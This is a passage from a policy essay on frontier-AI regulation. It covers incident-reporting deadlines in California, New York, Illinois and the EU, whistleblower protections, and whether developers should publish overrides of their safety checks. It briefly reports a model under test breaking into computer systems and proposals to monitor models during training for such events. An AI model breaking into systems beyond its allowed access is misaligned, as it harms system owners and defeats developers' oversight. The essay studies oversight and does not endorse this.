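In the United States, the first official report can arrive on day 12, almost a week after the failed test that should have been a warning. The report need not mention that test or the exception. A regulator told on day 6 could have asked for proof that every customer's access had ended. The European report must describe the chain of events that led to the incident, and the final version, due within 60 days of the incident being resolved, must also cover failed safeguards.

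All the incident deadlines start when the company discovers the incident. If poor monitoring kept it from discovering the break-in until day 40, it could report to California on day 55 and still be on time. A company can therefore meet every deadline even if the people at risk hear nothing for weeks.

If Kite's framework had allowed no exceptions, the release would have broken California's and New York's laws on day 0. The "no duty" entries in the table would have stayed the same, because neither state requires a company to report its own violation. An employee might be the only person able to report it.

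### Protection for employees who report

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

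An evaluator who sees someone remove a failed test from an exception request might meet this condition, but one who only thinks a permitted exception was unwise probably would not. A product engineer who discovers a bypass may not count as a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law can still protect reports of legal violations.

If a covered employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard helps employees who can't see the company's private discussions. Illinois's act has similar protections but not this rule on proof. New York's final law omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

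California and Illinois also require large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The employee gets monthly updates, and directors and officers see the reports at least quarterly, unless the employee has accused them. So the law requires companies to tell directors about complaints, but doesn't require them to report the exceptions themselves. Quarterly reports are also far too slow when an exception lasts four days. A complaint about an open exception should reach the board's safety committee the same day.

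The EU code lists a ban on retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, along with staff surveys and internal channels that people actually use. When the Commission published the code, the independent experts who had led the drafting warned that legal protections for whistleblowers were limited. They recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office, with anonymous communication and fixed response times.

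### Should companies publish their overrides?

Publishing overrides would let outsiders challenge a company's reasoning. Critics could dispute the GPT-5.3-Codex release because OpenAI had published both its framework and its interpretation. If OpenAI had made the same decision in a private memo, critics would have had much less to dispute.

Publication would also help lawmakers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. Exceptions would be useful evidence because they show which rules companies find hardest to follow.

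Useful comparisons between developers would need a shared definition of an exception, the number of occasions on which each check applied, and an auditor who looks for missing entries. If one company grants 12 exceptions in 60 releases and another grants three in six, the first has four times as many exceptions but a lower rate, 20 per cent against 50 per cent. A company that records every exception will also look worse than one that labels its exceptions as approvals.

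The states' own reports won't allow such comparisons. California will publish yearly figures on critical safety incidents from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, but the figures will be anonymised and combined. The states also won't have to include exceptions that caused no incident.

The best argument for keeping an override secret is that disclosure could help attackers. If the developer of Kite had announced on day 0 that one of its cyber safeguards was untested, attackers would have known where to look for a weakness. The California Legislature relied on a similar argument when it exempted incident reports from public records requests, finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a reason to delay publication or leave out details, but it is a weak reason to keep a regulator uninformed, since all three states already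 keep incident reports confidential.

A second objection is that publicity gives people a reason not to record overrides. An executive who expects press coverage or a $1 million penalty may call an exception a routine approval or discuss it only by phone. Regulators can reduce this temptation by giving companies credit for prompt reports and penalising concealed exceptions more heavily than reported ones. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

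Regulators should receive a confidential copy of every exception for a model with dangerous capabilities within three days. The public should get a shorter account once the exception has ended and staff have fixed any weakness, but no later than six months after approval. This account should name the check, the reason for the exception, the substitute safeguards and the result of the delayed test. If a weakness is still open after six months, the company can withhold the technical details but should disclose that the exception exists.

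This would not overwhelm a regulator. The EU code was drafted on the assumption that it would cover between five and 15 companies. If 15 companies each granted a dozen exceptions a year, the AI Office would receive 180 reports, fewer than one per working day. The office would need staff who understand the reports and have the authority to ask questions.

### Proposals to go further

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, a year after lobbying against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as models breaking into computer systems. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

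This would address a weakness in the current definition of a critical safety incident, which may not cover a break-in by a model under test, like the one at Hugging Face, if nobody is hurt. Required monitoring would make such events easier to detect. But the state wouldn't learn that an executive had let a run continue despite an alert unless the law also covered exceptions to the monitoring.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expensive requirements could be a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he acknowledged that the protections might still be needed. OpenAI itself had warned in 2025 that young companies often can't afford to comply. This objection is weaker if the new duties apply only above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but it grows stronger if lawmakers later extend them to smaller companies, which can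 also train dangerous models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader legislation in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI laboratories and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

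Evaluators inside the laboratory could learn of an override while there was still time to object. In the Kite example, one of them could have read the request on day 0 and checked on day 6 that staff had closed every connection. They would need to be able to see the override log, question the requester and contact the regulator without the company's permission. The company shouldn't choose or pay them. They should also move between companies every year or two, because people who work beside the same colleagues for long may start to share their view of which risks are reasonable.

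Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would be a new check, and a company under pressure would eventually ask to shorten it. The law should settle in advance whether anyone can approve such a request. If so, the decision should belong to someone outside the company, and the evaluators should see the request before it is decided.
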